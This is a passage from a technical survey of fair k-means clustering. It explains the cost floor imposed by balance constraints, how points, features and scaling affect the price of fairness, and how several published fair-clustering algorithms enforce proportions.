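The floor can be above zero even when the groups overlap. Suppose 55% of A is at 0 and 45% at 10, and B has the reverse split. The optimal pairing matches people at the same location wherever it can, which leaves 10% of each group to be paired across the full distance. So $W^2$ is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the floor is 2.5. In general, with two tight clusters a distance $D$ apart, the floor is $p_0p_1D^2$ times the group gap.

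With two clusters, the best perfectly fair clustering in this example costs about 4.5 per point. A third cluster lowers this to 2.5, and adding more clusters doesn't lower it further. The third cluster contains the leftover As at 0 and the leftover Bs at 10, so its centre is at 5, where there are no points. The unconstrained cost is already 0 at k = 2, so even with a 55/45 split, the ratio of fair to unconstrained cost can be arbitrarily large if the clusters are tight enough.

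The worst case remains even when the proportions are relaxed somewhat. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (2023) proves this for k-centre clustering, in which the cost is the largest distance from any point to its centre. For every k of at least 2, the price of fairness can be arbitrarily high even if each cluster may miss its required group counts by a number of points proportional to the average cluster size. The same reasoning applies to k-means, because if the requirement still forces even one person into the far cluster, the fair cost is positive and grows with the distance, while the unconstrained cost stays at 0.

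### More than two groups, and Wasserstein barycentres

With three groups, a fair clustering links people in triples, one from each group, instead of pairs. The same algebra gives a transport term, the sum of $p_ip_j\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$ over the three pairs in the triple, and a second term for the distance from the triple's weighted average to its centre. The floor is the lowest possible average of the transport term. It is at least the sum of $p_ip_jW^2$ over pairs of groups, because the triples contain a pairing of every two groups and $W^2$ is the lowest average squared distance any such pairing can reach. It can be strictly higher, since the best pairings of A with B, B with C and A with C may not fit together into triples.

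This lowest cost is well known in optimal transport. The Wasserstein barycentre of several distributions is the distribution with the lowest average squared Wasserstein distance to all of them. It averages the distributions by moving their points through space rather than overlaying them. *Estimating Barycenters of Measures in High Dimensions* (2020) proves that it can be found by linking points across the distributions and taking the weighted average of each linked set, which is the construction above. *Approximative Algorithms for Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Free-Support Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) relates the search for the lowest-cost links to the pairwise Wasserstein distances.

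In practice, people often want a barycentre with at most k points. Song, Mo and Ding (2025) explain in *Relax and Merge* that finding one is a fair k-means problem. Each distribution is a protected group, the k points are the cluster centres, and every cluster has the right proportions because each centre must receive the same weight from every group. Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) proved in *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* that the barycentre and fair k-means costs are equal up to a factor of the number of groups, when each group contributes equally and points may be divided between clusters.

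With no limit on the number of points, the barycentre of a single distribution is the distribution itself, at a cost of 0. No single distribution can equal two different ones, so their barycentre has a cost above 0. A fair clustering cannot go below that cost, however many clusters it has. Limiting the barycentre to k points adds the ordinary clustering cost.

With three or more groups, the lowest-cost links are harder to find. Song and colleagues take each group in turn as a hub, match every other group to it by the lowest-cost one-to-one pairing, and keep the hub with the lowest total. They proved that for groups of equal size, this total is at most twice the lowest possible. The linked sets are examples of fairlets, which are very small sets of points that have the required proportions. Making each fairlet its own cluster gives a fair clustering, so the method also gives an estimate of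 the floor that is at most twice its true value.

### Two datasets of 21 points

Mantuano and colleagues also divided their two artificial datasets into two, four and five perfectly fair clusters, which lets us test these predictions. They drew all the points in SYNTHETIC-A from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution regardless of group, and those in SYNTHETIC-B from a separate Gaussian for each group. The costs in the table are sums over the 21 points.

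| k | A: unconstrained | A: fair | A: price | B: unconstrained | B: fair | B: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.756 | 1.948 | 1.11 | 1.905 | 3.013 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.157 | 1.173 | 1.01 | 0.868 | 2.859 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 0.753 | 0.874 | 1.16 | 0.652 | 2.783 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.721 | 1.42 | 0.468 | 2.723 | 5.82 |

The unconstrained costs of the two datasets are similar, and between two and five clusters they fall by 71% in A and 75% in B. The fair cost falls by 63% in A but by only 10% in B, which is the plateau expected from the floor. Every triple in B must span three separate clouds of points, so its average lies between the clouds. Extra clusters can only group these averages more finely, which reduces the cost little because the averages are already close together.

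We can estimate how close B's fair cost is to its floor. Perfect fairness allows at most seven clusters here. With seven, each cluster is a single triple, so the lowest cost is the floor itself. The cost falls by 0.154, 0.076 and 0.060 as the number of clusters rises from two to three, four and five. If neither of the two remaining steps lowers it by more than 0.060, the floor is at least 2.60. Transport would then account for at least 86% of the fair cost with two clusters and 95% with five. The same estimate for A puts its floor between about 0.4 and 0.72. A's floor is above 0 even though its groups share a distribution, because random samples of seven points never line up exactly.

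The price of fairness in A also dips to 1.01 at three clusters before it climbs, so a single value of k can be misleading. An analyst who tried only k = 3 would conclude that fairness barely raises the k-means objective on this dataset, but with five clusters the increase is 42%.

The exact solver proved that all four fair costs in A and the first two in B are optimal. With four and five clusters in B, it ran for an hour without proving an optimum, and its best lower limits on the cost were 51% and 74% below the cost of the best clustering it had found. All four fair methods returned the same costs, 2.783 and 2.723, so a better clustering is unlikely. The solver's limits alone show that the price is at least 2.1 with four clusters and 1.5 with five. The unconstrained costs are the best of 100 runs of Lloyd's algorithm, and if those runs missed the optimum, the true prices are slightly higher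 than the table gives.

The dependence on k also appears in real data. On the 40,004 married and single bank customers, Mantuano and colleagues required almost perfect fairness, a balance within about 1% of the highest possible. Their most accurate method had a price of 1.00 with two clusters, 1.05 with five, 1.15 with ten and 1.19 with fifteen. No solver proved these clusterings optimal, so the true prices could be somewhat lower. The fair cost kept falling, from 2,397 with two clusters to 951 with ten and 810 with fifteen. Married and single customers therefore overlap far more in these features than the groups in SYNTHETIC-B do, and the floor on their fair cost is too low to produce a plateau at the numbers of clusters tested.

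## Do more points or more features raise the price of fairness?

Whether more points or more features raise the price of fairness depends on how the protected groups are spread over the data. With more points, more of them usually have to change cluster to meet a hard balance requirement, and with more features, points lie farther apart. Both effects raise the constrained objective, but the unconstrained objective also grows with points and features, and the price is the ratio of the two.

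### More points, same distribution

Suppose two groups of equal size come from the same distribution, and an unconstrained clustering divides them into k equal clusters. A person's group then has nothing to do with their position, so any imbalance in a cluster is due to chance, like a surplus of heads in a series of coin tosses. The fraction of group A that falls in a cluster and the fraction of group B both vary around 1/k. With n points in total, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{k-1}/(k\sqrt n)$. The average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. Adding up the clusters gives

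$$\text{gap}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2(k-1)}{\pi n}},\qquad \text{moves}\approx\frac n2\times\text{gap}=\sqrt{\frac{n(k-1)}{2\pi}}$$

With ten clusters, the share of points that must move falls from about 3.8% in a dataset of 1,000 points (38 points) to about 0.12% in a dataset of 1,000,000 (1,200 points).

The percentage increase in the k-means objective can fall even faster than this share, because a larger dataset has more points close to the boundaries. For example, suppose n people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2, and k is 2. The centres are at 0.5 and 1.5, and the unconstrained objective is n/12. If m people must change clusters, the best choice is the m/2 As just left of the midpoint and the m/2 Bs just right of it (or the reverse). Their average distance from the midpoint is m/n, so each move adds 2m/n on average, for a total of 2m²/n. When the imbalance is due to chance, m²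 is n/4 on average, so the expected increase is 0.5 however many people there are. That is 0.6% of the unconstrained objective with 1,000 people and 0.0006% with a million.

When groups are unequal, the gap produced by chance depends mostly on the size of the smaller one. If one group has 500 of a million records and there are ten equal clusters, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.05, compared with 0.002 for two groups of half a million. But closing the 0.05 gap requires moving only about 27 records.

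The same arithmetic shows whether an observed imbalance could be chance. The bank data of Mantuano and colleagues has 0.47 single customers per married one, and the worst of ten unconstrained clusters has a balance of 0.09. In a cluster of 4,000 people, chance would rarely move the balance more than 0.03 from 0.47. Even in a cluster of 100, chance would rarely take the balance below 0.27. So single and married customers do differ in these features, and collecting data on more customers would not remove the imbalance.

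### More points, different distributions

If the groups differ, the gap settles at a fixed value as n grows, and the number of moves grows in proportion to n. The earlier example with two cluster centres 10 apart shows the contrast when the analyst moves the points nearest the boundary.

| Groups | Points | Points that must move | Share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% | 1.7 |
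| Same distribution | 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.04% | 1.01 |
| Split 55/45 and 45/55 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 4.1 |
| Split 55/45 and 45/55 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 4.1 |

In the last row, 50,000 people change cluster, but the price of fairness is the same as when 50 people do. Readers therefore can't infer much about the price of fairness from the number of people moved unless they also know the size of the dataset.

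Research on coresets gives a more general argument that the number of points alone cannot determine the price. A coreset is a small weighted subset that stands in for the full data. *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* (2020) requires a coreset for fair clustering to give nearly the same lowest cost as the full data for every set of k centres and every choice of how many members of each group go to each cluster.

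*Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints* (2019) constructs small weighted subsets of the data, called coresets, for fair k-means. A coreset has nearly the same fair cost and unconstrained cost as the full data, and so nearly the same price of fairness, and its size does not depend on the number of points. Early constructions were impractical with many features because their size grew either with the number of points or exponentially with the number of features. *Coresets for Constrained Clustering* (2023) credits work from 2022 with the first fair coresets that avoid both problems, for k-median, a relative of k-means that uses unsquared distances.

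### Features that track the group and features that don't

An irrelevant feature, such as a column of random numbers, adds its variance to the k-means objective of nearly every clustering. This raises the fair and unconstrained objectives by the same amount, so the ratio between them falls towards 1. A feature that tracks group membership separates the two groups, and an unconstrained clustering can follow that separation, but a fair one has to mix the groups within clusters.

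We can calculate the price of fairness exactly in a case with two large groups of equal size and two clusters. In this case, every irrelevant feature is normally distributed with variance 1. Every tracking feature also has variance 1 within each group, but the group averages are 2 apart. The total variance is the number of irrelevant features plus twice the number of tracking features, and the best perfectly fair clustering lowers this total by only 2/π, or about 0.64.

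| Irrelevant features | Tracking features | Unconstrained cost per point | Fair cost per point | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.36 | 9.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.64 | 11.36 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5 | 14.96 | 19.36 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 20 | 30.00 | 49.36 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 5 | 104.96 | 109.36 | 1.04 |

Going from 10 to 100 irrelevant features lowers the price of fairness from 1.29 to 1.04, although the fairness constraint still adds 4.40 per point to the objective. The price is low because neither the fair nor the unconstrained clustering explains much of the variation, so it doesn't show that the fair clustering is good.

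Adding tracking features raises the price in this example, but only towards a limit of 2, because each one also adds variance unrelated to the group. Adding a weak tracking feature can lower the price. With a single feature on which the groups differ by one standard deviation, the price is 1.37, and a second feature of the same kind reduces it to 1.23. The price depends on how much of the variation separates the groups, compared with how much remains inside the unconstrained clusters.

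The price of fairness can have a low upper limit on real data with many features. Kim and colleagues scaled every feature to a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of features, and the objective of the best fair clustering cannot exceed that total. Dividing the total by the unconstrained objective gives the upper limit on the price, which is 3.1 for the Adult census data with five features, 4.0 for the bank data with six, and 2.3 for a census sample with 66. The census sample has the lowest limit even though it was divided into 20 clusters and the other two datasets into ten.

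*Performance of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform for k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2018) proves that the number of features can be reduced with little effect on the k-means objective, much as coresets reduce the number of points. Projecting the data onto a random subspace with on the order of $\log(k/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions changes the objective of every clustering by a factor of at most 1+ε. This includes the fair clusterings, so the price of fairness changes by a factor of at most (1+ε)². With ε = 0.05, a price of 1.15 stays between 1.04 and 1.27. The number of dimensions needed depends on k and ε, not on the original number of features.

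### Distance concentration

In high dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal relative to their size, so a point's nearest centre might be only slightly closer than the others. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per feature, so with d independent features its average grows like d but its standard deviation only like √d. The distance itself therefore grows like √d, while its spread stays about constant.

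*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates how distances become relatively more similar in high dimensions, using 10,000 distances between points from a standard normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, none of the distances is below 20 and most are around 25. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) derives the rate at which this happens. For a fixed number of points, the difference between the largest and smallest distance, divided by the smallest, shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

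As the number of dimensions grows, the relative difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest neighbours vanishes. *High-dimensional p-norms* (2013) proves that the absolute difference does not necessarily go to zero for a fixed number of points. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) finds that for Euclidean distance, the absolute difference tends to a constant that depends on the number of points but not on the number of dimensions.

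The cost of fairness depends on the absolute difference between a point's squared distances to the two centres, because reassigning the point raises the k-means objective by that amount. Suppose the squared distances are 4 and 16, so the move adds 12. Adding a thousand irrelevant features with variance 1 raises them to about 1,004 and 1,016. The second centre was twice as far away as the first and is now only 0.6% farther, but the move still adds 12. That increase is now a much smaller fraction of the total objective.

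This calculation assumes that both clusters have the same average on every irrelevant feature. In a real sample the averages differ slightly, and each point pulls its own cluster's centre towards itself. With 500 points per cluster and 1,000 irrelevant features, this adds about 4 to the apparent increase in the objective from moving a point. Recomputing the centres afterwards removes the extra 4 on average.

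Concentration also depends on the data having no strong cluster structure. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) points out that it does not apply while the distribution of distances has several peaks, for example when distances within clusters are clearly shorter than distances between them. If each new feature separates the clusters further, the increase in the objective from reassigning a point to another cluster grows along with the unconstrained objective. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) adds that a vanishing relative difference does not make neighbours arbitrary. In some of its simulations of noisy data, the relative difference went to zero, but a point's nearest neighbour was still very probably the true one.

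### Pairing people is harder than balancing clusters

The number of features has a large effect on the lower bound on the fair cost that comes from pairing people across groups. In finite samples this bound is above zero even when both groups follow the same distribution, and the number of features affects how fast it falls as the samples grow.

*A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (2021) shows that, with $d$ features, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of $n$ points and its distribution is of order $n^{-1/d}$ if the density has upper and lower bounds. The distance between two such samples shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes about $2^d$ times as many points. Increasing the samples from a thousand to a million points divides the squared distance by about 16 with five features, by 4 with ten and by only 1.2 with 66.

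*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that the d in this rate can be the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of columns. If 66 census answers largely follow from a few underlying circumstances, the samples approach each other much faster than they would with d = 66. The rate can also change as n grows.

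Cluster proportions avoid this problem because, with a fixed k, the two groups only need similar numbers of people in each of k regions, and nobody needs a close counterpart. The group gap in the calculation above shrinks like 1/√n, and d does not appear in the formula. *Statistical Optimal Transport via Factored Couplings* (2018) uses the same idea to estimate transport costs, matching individuals through k intermediate points, called hubs, instead of directly. The paper proves an error bound of order $n^{-1/2}$, though the constant may still depend on k and d.

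The transport cost can be large even when the price of fairness is close to 1. Suppose both groups have 500 members drawn from a standard normal distribution in 300 dimensions. Almost no two people are closer than 20, so a perfectly fair clustering has a cost floor of at least about 100 per person. The total variance is 300, and splitting 1,000 such points into two clusters removes at most about 2.4 of it, so the price of perfect fairness with two clusters is below 1.01. Difficulty in pairing people across groups raises the price substantially only when there are so many clusters that each holds just a few people, because the unconstrained cost then falls below the floor.

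An experiment by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. To save time, they divided the data into random blocks and paired people only within a block. Larger blocks offer closer matches, but beyond about 1,000 people per block, the k-means objective under the fairness constraint hardly changed on any of their three datasets, including the census sample with 66 features. Pairing across the full dataset took 11 to 33 times as long per iteration as using blocks of 1,024.

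Sample size matters more for results with many clusters. Chierichetti and colleagues found that as k grew, the fair cost converged to the cost of the fairlets that their method builds first. They had reduced their hospital dataset to 1,000 records. A smaller sample leaves people with fewer close counterparts in the other group, so some of that remaining cost may reflect the sample size rather than a real difference between men and women.

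### How scaling changes the price

The k-means cost adds up squared differences, so multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its contribution by 100. Analysts therefore rescale the features before clustering, and the common rescaling methods weight the features differently.

Min-max scaling maps the smallest value of each feature to 0 and the largest to 1. A yes/no feature with equal numbers of each answer then has a variance of 0.25. A numerical feature with a few extreme values, such as account balance, has a much smaller variance because most of its values end up close together. Scaling to unit variance gives all features the same variance. Length normalisation divides each point by its distance from the origin, so only the proportions between its features matter.

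Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B answer yes to a question, the groups are equally large, and an unrelated numerical feature has a range of ten standard deviations. After min-max scaling, the numerical feature has a variance of 0.01. Unconstrained k-means with two clusters splits people by their answer, which leaves a cost of 0.01. The groups differ by 60 percentage points, so the fair cost is at least ¼ × 0.6 = 0.15, and the price is at least 15. If both features of the same data are instead scaled to unit variance, the same split leaves a cost of 1 out of a total of 2, so the price is at most 2.

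On real data the effect is usually smaller. Kim and colleagues' fair algorithm has a price of 1.23 on the bank data with unit variance. Adding length normalisation raises this to 1.27, but on Adult it lowers the price. Mantuano and colleagues used min-max scaling on their version of the bank data and got 1.15, also with ten clusters. However, they used seven features instead of six and compared married with single customers, whereas Kim and colleagues compared married customers with everyone else, so the difference between 1.15 and 1.23 cannot be attributed to scaling alone.

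### What published comparisons can isolate

Few published experiments on fair k-means vary only the number of points or only the number of features. Researchers more often vary the number of clusters, k. *Variational Fair Clustering* (2019) reports that, on the same data, the gap between the fair and unconstrained objectives widens as k grows. *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (2019) reports fair objectives at most 15% above the unconstrained ones for up to ten clusters, and it uses a census dataset of 500,000 points to measure running time. Mantuano and colleagues use two artificial datasets that have the same numbers of points and features but differ in how the groups are distributed.

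Standard datasets differ in several ways at once. Those of Mantuano and colleagues range from 5,000 points with seven features to almost 2.5 million with 25, and the protected attribute is sex in some, marital status in others and whether a water plant was under attack in another. Comparing two samples of the same data can also mislead. On a sample of 5,000 bank customers, their method reached 84% of the highest possible balance with ten clusters while raising the k-means objective only 0.6% above the lowest unconstrained value. On the 40,004 customers, the increase was 8% at 70% of the highest balance and 13% at 90%. This difference can't be attributed to sample size alone, because the smaller sample includes the few divorced customers, who lower the balance target for single customers too.

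The largest datasets show no consistent pattern either. Kim and colleagues generated a million points with two features, drawing each group from its own ten normal distributions. With ten clusters, near-perfect fairness raised the objective from 0.058 to 0.669, a price of fairness of 11.5. The census data has more points (2.5 million) and more features (25), but Mantuano and colleagues' price was only 1.11 with the same number of clusters, at a balance of 0.90 out of a possible 0.94.

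An analyst can separate the causes on their own data by changing one thing at a time. Clustering random subsamples of different sizes, with the same features, scaling and k, shows the effect of the number of points. Adding copies of existing columns with their values shuffled among people shows the effect of irrelevant features. Shuffling the group labels and repeating the fair clustering gives a baseline price of fairness due to chance and the algorithm alone. Any excess over this baseline comes from differences between the groups.

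## How do algorithms enforce the proportions, and what does each give away?

Researchers nearly always measure the price of fairness using a fair clustering found by an algorithm, and its objective may be higher than that of the best fair clustering. The size of this gap depends on how the algorithm handles a circular problem, in which the best centres depend on who is in each cluster and who is in each cluster depends on the centres. In ordinary k-means, once the centres are fixed, everyone joins the nearest one. Under a hard constraint, a person's cluster also depends on where everyone else goes. The methods below differ mainly in what they fix first, and that step is usually where they lose quality.

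### Fairlets first, then clustering

Chierichetti and colleagues begin with fairlets, very small balanced sets that can be combined into fair clusters. If the two groups are equally large and the target balance is 1, each fairlet is a pair with one member from each group. The algorithm computes the distance between every possible pair and finds the matching with the lowest total distance. It then picks one member of each matched pair as a representative and clusters the representatives with an ordinary algorithm, counting each one twice. Both members of a pair go in their representative's cluster. A union of balanced sets is at least as balanced as the least balanced of them, so the ordinary algorithm can merge pairs in any way without breaking the constraint.

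For a target balance of 1/t, where t is a whole number, a fairlet has one member of one group and up to t members of the other. The algorithm finds these sets by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, which sends units through a network of links with limited capacities so that the total distance travelled is as small as possible. Here each link joins an A to a B and is as long as the distance between them, and the capacities give each person between one and t partners. If two linked people both have other partners, removing the link between them lowers the total distance and still leaves each with a partner. The best flow therefore divides people into sets in which one person is linked to all the others.

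The method handles two groups, and its running time grows at least with the square of the number of points. For k-median, Chierichetti and colleagues prove that the result's objective is at most about t + 2.73 times the lowest fair objective. They prove no bound for k-means, where matchings with the same total distance can lead to different objectives. For example, the eight people on a line have group A at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and group B at 4, 7, 8 and 9. Every B is to the right of every A, so every matching has a total distance of 22. Matching in sorted order (0 with 4, 1 with 7, 2 with 8, 3 with 9) leads to the lowest fair k-means objective for two clusters, 66. Matching 0 with 9, 1 with 8, 2 with 7 and 3 with 4 leads to 78 at best.

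Matching on squared distances loses nothing when the points lie on a line, groups A and B are equally large and the clusters must be perfectly fair. For any centres, the fair assignment with the lowest objective gives the leftmost cluster the lowest As and the lowest Bs, the next cluster the next lowest, and so on, so points matched in sorted order end up in the same cluster. With two or more features there is no such order, and the best matching can pair points whose midpoints cluster poorly. In the small example from Kim and colleagues, matching first gave an objective of 10.22 instead of 9.82.

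*Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) replaced the matching with a procedure whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points. The procedure lays a randomly shifted grid over the data and keeps splitting occupied cells into smaller ones until each holds one point or is tiny. Then, starting from the largest cell, it finds approximately the fewest points to remove from the smaller cells inside it so that the removed points are balanced and so are those left in each smaller cell. It groups the removed points into fairlets and repeats the step in each smaller cell. The procedure is fast because it needs only the number of points from each group in each cell.

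The grid also lowers this version's clustering quality, because two neighbours on opposite sides of a large cell's boundary count as far apart. As a result, the factor in its guarantee, again for k-median, grows with the number of features and with the logarithm of the number of points. In return, the method of Backurs and colleagues allows any target ratio p/q, whereas the original method needed 1/t. A dataset with nine women for every ten men can therefore have a target of 9/10.

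Large values of p and q restrict the clustering, because a fairlet can hold up to p + q points. When Mantuano and colleagues ran this method on the 40,004 married and single bank customers, the target for fifteen clusters was about 0.465, and the closest fraction they could use was 415/893. A fairlet could then hold 1,308 customers, and the whole dataset could consist of as few as 31 fairlets, which leaves very little choice in how to merge them into fifteen clusters. A target of 6/13, or 0.462, would limit each fairlet to 19 customers. An analyst who uses fairlets should therefore round the target down to a simple fraction, which Mantuano and colleagues also found makes the method faster.

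### Centres first, then a fair assignment

*Fair Algorithms for Clustering* reverses the order. It runs ordinary k-means, keeps the centres, and then looks for the cheapest fair way to assign people to them. Let $c_{ij}$ be the squared distance from person $i$ to centre $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the fraction of person $i$ that goes to cluster $j$. If group $g$ must make up between $\beta_g$ and $\alpha_g$ of every cluster, the problem is

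$$\min\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta_g\sum_i x_{ij}\le\sum_{i\in G_g}x_{ij}\le\alpha_g\sum_i x_{ij},\qquad \sum_j x_{ij}=1,\qquad x_{ij}\ge 0$$

with the first condition holding for every group and every cluster. This is a linear program.

The linear program may split some people between clusters, so the algorithm rounds its solution. Anyone already assigned to a single cluster stays there. For the rest, a second linear program keeps each cluster's size, and its count from each group, within one person of the fractional values. Each solution either assigns someone to a single cluster or leaves so few split people in some count that the algorithm can drop the limit on that count. The algorithm repeats this step until nobody is split. Rounding never raises the objective, but it can break the proportions slightly. If each person belongs to at most Δ groups, a count can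 miss its limit by up to 4Δ + 3 people. For groups that don't overlap, a different rounding method reduces this to 3.

If the ordinary clustering costs at most ρ times the lowest possible k-means cost, some fair assignment to its centres costs at most $(2+\sqrt\rho)^2$ times the best fair clustering, or 9 times when ρ = 1. The best fair clustering is unknown, but sending each of its clusters as a whole to the nearest ordinary centre would give such an assignment, because merged fair clusters are still fair. By the triangle inequality, each person's distance to the new centre is at most twice their distance to their centre in the best fair clustering, plus their distance to the nearest ordinary centre. The bound on the cost follows from this. *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* gives the factor as ρ + 2 because it defines cost, and therefore ρ, using the square root of the k-means cost.

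Reassigning points to the centres found by unconstrained k-means can raise the objective more than necessary, because those centres reflect the differences that fairness requires the clusters to ignore. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with A split equally between (0, 3) and (0, −3), and B between (10, 3) and (10, −3). Ordinary k-means with two clusters separates A from B, with centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and an objective of 9 per person. Perfect fairness requires each A to share a centre with a B, and each such pair adds 118 to the objective whichever centre it goes to. All perfectly fair assignments to these centres therefore tie at 59 per person, including those that mix the upper and lower points at random. Recomputing the centres after a random choice lowers the objective to about 34 per person, while the best fair clustering separates the upper people from the lower ones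 and reaches 25.

The linear program has one variable for each pair of person and centre, so its size grows in proportion to n for a fixed k. The implementation in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* clustered 500,000 census records on a laptop in under 30 minutes. Missing a limit by three people does little harm in a cluster of thousands, but in a small cluster an error of one person can remove a group altogether, as Vakilian (2026) points out in *Tight Approximations for Pairwise Fair Clustering via Scalar Repair on Tree Embeddings*.

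Finding the lowest-objective assignment that puts each person in a single cluster and meets the proportions exactly is NP-hard in general. Vakilian also shows that this assignment's objective can be four times that of the linear program's fractional solution, even with only two centres, when there are three groups and no group may outnumber another by more than two to one. No rounding method can therefore always keep both the exact proportions and the fractional solution's low objective.

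### Alternating between a fair assignment and new centres

Mantuano and colleagues keep the structure of Lloyd's algorithm and replace its assignment step. Their most accurate method, MPFC, solves a binary program, which is a linear program in which every variable must be 0 or 1. With $b$ as the target balance, the program is

$$\min\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in G_g}x_{ij}\;\ge\; b\sum_{i\in G_{g'}}x_{ij}\;\;\text{for all } g\ne g' \text{ and all } j$$

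Each person must go to exactly one cluster, and no cluster may be empty. The balance constraint is the definition of balance multiplied out, so the result meets the target exactly. Three groups and fifteen clusters require 90 balance constraints. An analyst can add others, such as limits on cluster size or a rule that two particular people must share a cluster.

The update step then moves each centre to the average of its cluster. If the solver finds the best assignment each time, the k-means objective can never rise, because the solver can always keep the previous assignment. In the example with four places, this recovers everything the centres-first method lost. Once a random mix puts both centres near (5, 0), one slightly above the other, the next assignment separates the upper people from the lower ones, and the objective falls to 25.

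Alternating the two steps can still stop before it reaches the best clustering. With the eight people side by side, starting from the unconstrained centres at 2 and 8 gives a perfectly fair clustering with an objective of 67, which further repetition doesn't change. Starting from the points at 0 and 7 gives the best clustering, with an objective of 66, in the first assignment. Mantuano and colleagues therefore run the method up to 100 times from different random starts and keep the best result. They don't prove a bound on how far that result can be from the optimum.

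Solving a binary program in every round is slow, and Mantuano and colleagues give 100,000 points as the practical limit. Their second method, MS-FlowFC, assigns one group at a time. Everyone in the largest group goes to the nearest centre. The next group must then fit the counts that are already there. If the groups are numbered in order of size, the number of members of group $l$ in cluster $j$ must lie between

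$$\text{LB}_{jl}=\max_{l'<l}\; b\,|C_j\cap G_{l'}|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{UB}_{jl}=\min_{l'<l}\;\frac{1}{b}\,|C_j\cap G_{l'}|$$

For example, if the target balance is 0.42 and a cluster has 5,000 married customers, it must have between 2,100 and 11,904 single ones. A third group has to satisfy the limits from both groups already in place, so the formulas take the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit.

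Each stage is a minimum-cost flow problem. It assigns people to centres to minimise the total squared distance, while keeping the number of people at each centre within limits. Fast algorithms solve this exactly and assign each person to a single centre. The limits are rarely whole numbers, so the method rounds them inwards. If this leaves no solution, it relaxes them by one person at a time where this is least likely to compromise the target. The balance can then fall slightly short of the target, but the shortfall is negligible when there are many more people than clusters.

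MS-FlowFC loses quality because it assigns the largest group first and never moves those points afterward. In the earlier example with ten As and twenty Bs, moving two Bs near the boundary could raise the objective less than moving one A from deep inside its cluster, but MS-FlowFC would still have to move the A. On the two artificial datasets of 21 points, MPFC matched the best known fair clustering in all eight tests, and MS-FlowFC matched it in five. MS-FlowFC also handles only one sensitive attribute at a time. On the 2.5 million census records, a single run took about 1.5 to 12 minutes.

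### Clustering 100 representatives instead of millions of points

The third method, S-MPFC, shrinks the data before enforcing fairness. It first runs ordinary k-means with a large number of clusters, called batches (100 in the experiments). It then replaces each batch with one representative at the average position of its members and records how many members come from each group. The binary program assigns whole batches to the k final clusters, using these counts in the balance constraint. The counts are exact, so the target also holds for the original points. Unlike a fairlet, a batch doesn't have to be balanced, so it can be as compact as the data allow.

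This gives up the ability to move only the people near a boundary. The census data have about 24,600 people per batch, so a cluster that needs 2,000 more women has to take a whole batch or exchange several. The assignment objective that Mantuano and colleagues print also gives every batch the same weight, although their update step weights batches by size. An assignment step that follows this formula can move a huge batch instead of a tiny one to save a little distance, even when that raises the true k-means objective much more.

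Assigning whole batches also makes the proportions hard to meet when one group is rare. In the water-treatment data, 54,584 of the 944,882 sensor readings come from periods of cyber attack, which gives a dataset balance of 0.0613. The strictest target in the experiments was 0.06. At that target, the 890,298 normal readings must be matched with at least 53,418 attack readings, leaving 1,166 to spare across all clusters. An average batch contains about 9,400 readings, and the solver has to combine whole batches so that every cluster gets enough attack readings without the total excess exceeding 1,166. If the attack readings resemble one another, they are probably concentrated in a few batches, which makes this harder.

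Mantuano and colleagues report that with ten and fifteen clusters at this target, the solver sometimes spent a long time looking for any valid assignment. The problem they describe is running time, not a higher objective. They mention no such difficulty at a target of 0.04, which would leave almost 19,000 attack readings to spare. They recommend using more representatives, which makes the batches smaller.

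### Choosing the pairs and the centres together

Kim and colleagues base their algorithm on the split of the fair objective into transport and clustering parts described above. They first fix the centres and score every possible pair of an A and a B by adding the pair's transport term to the squared distance from its weighted average to the nearest centre. A linear program finds the pairing with the lowest total score, dividing points among several partners if the groups differ in size. They then fix the pairing and run ordinary k-means on the weighted averages to get new centres. The two steps repeat until the centres stop moving.

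When the groups are equally large, the pairing step solves the same problem as MPFC's assignment step under perfect fairness. Each pair is scored by half the sum of its members' squared distances to their shared centre, so the pairing with the lowest total score gives the fair assignment with the lowest objective. MPFC then moves each centre to the average of its cluster, whereas Kim and colleagues run a complete k-means on the pairs' midpoints, which can move pairs between clusters.

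This sometimes helps. In the example of the eight people side by side, MPFC can stop at the clusters {0, 1, 4, 7} and {2, 3, 8, 9}, with an objective of 67. If the pairs are 0 with 4, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9, the midpoints are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and dividing them into {2} and {4, 5, 6} gives the optimal objective of 66. But pairing 0 with 7 and 1 with 4 instead ties with this in the pairing step, and the best result is then still 67. The method finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one, and the result depends on the starting centres and on how the linear program breaks ties.

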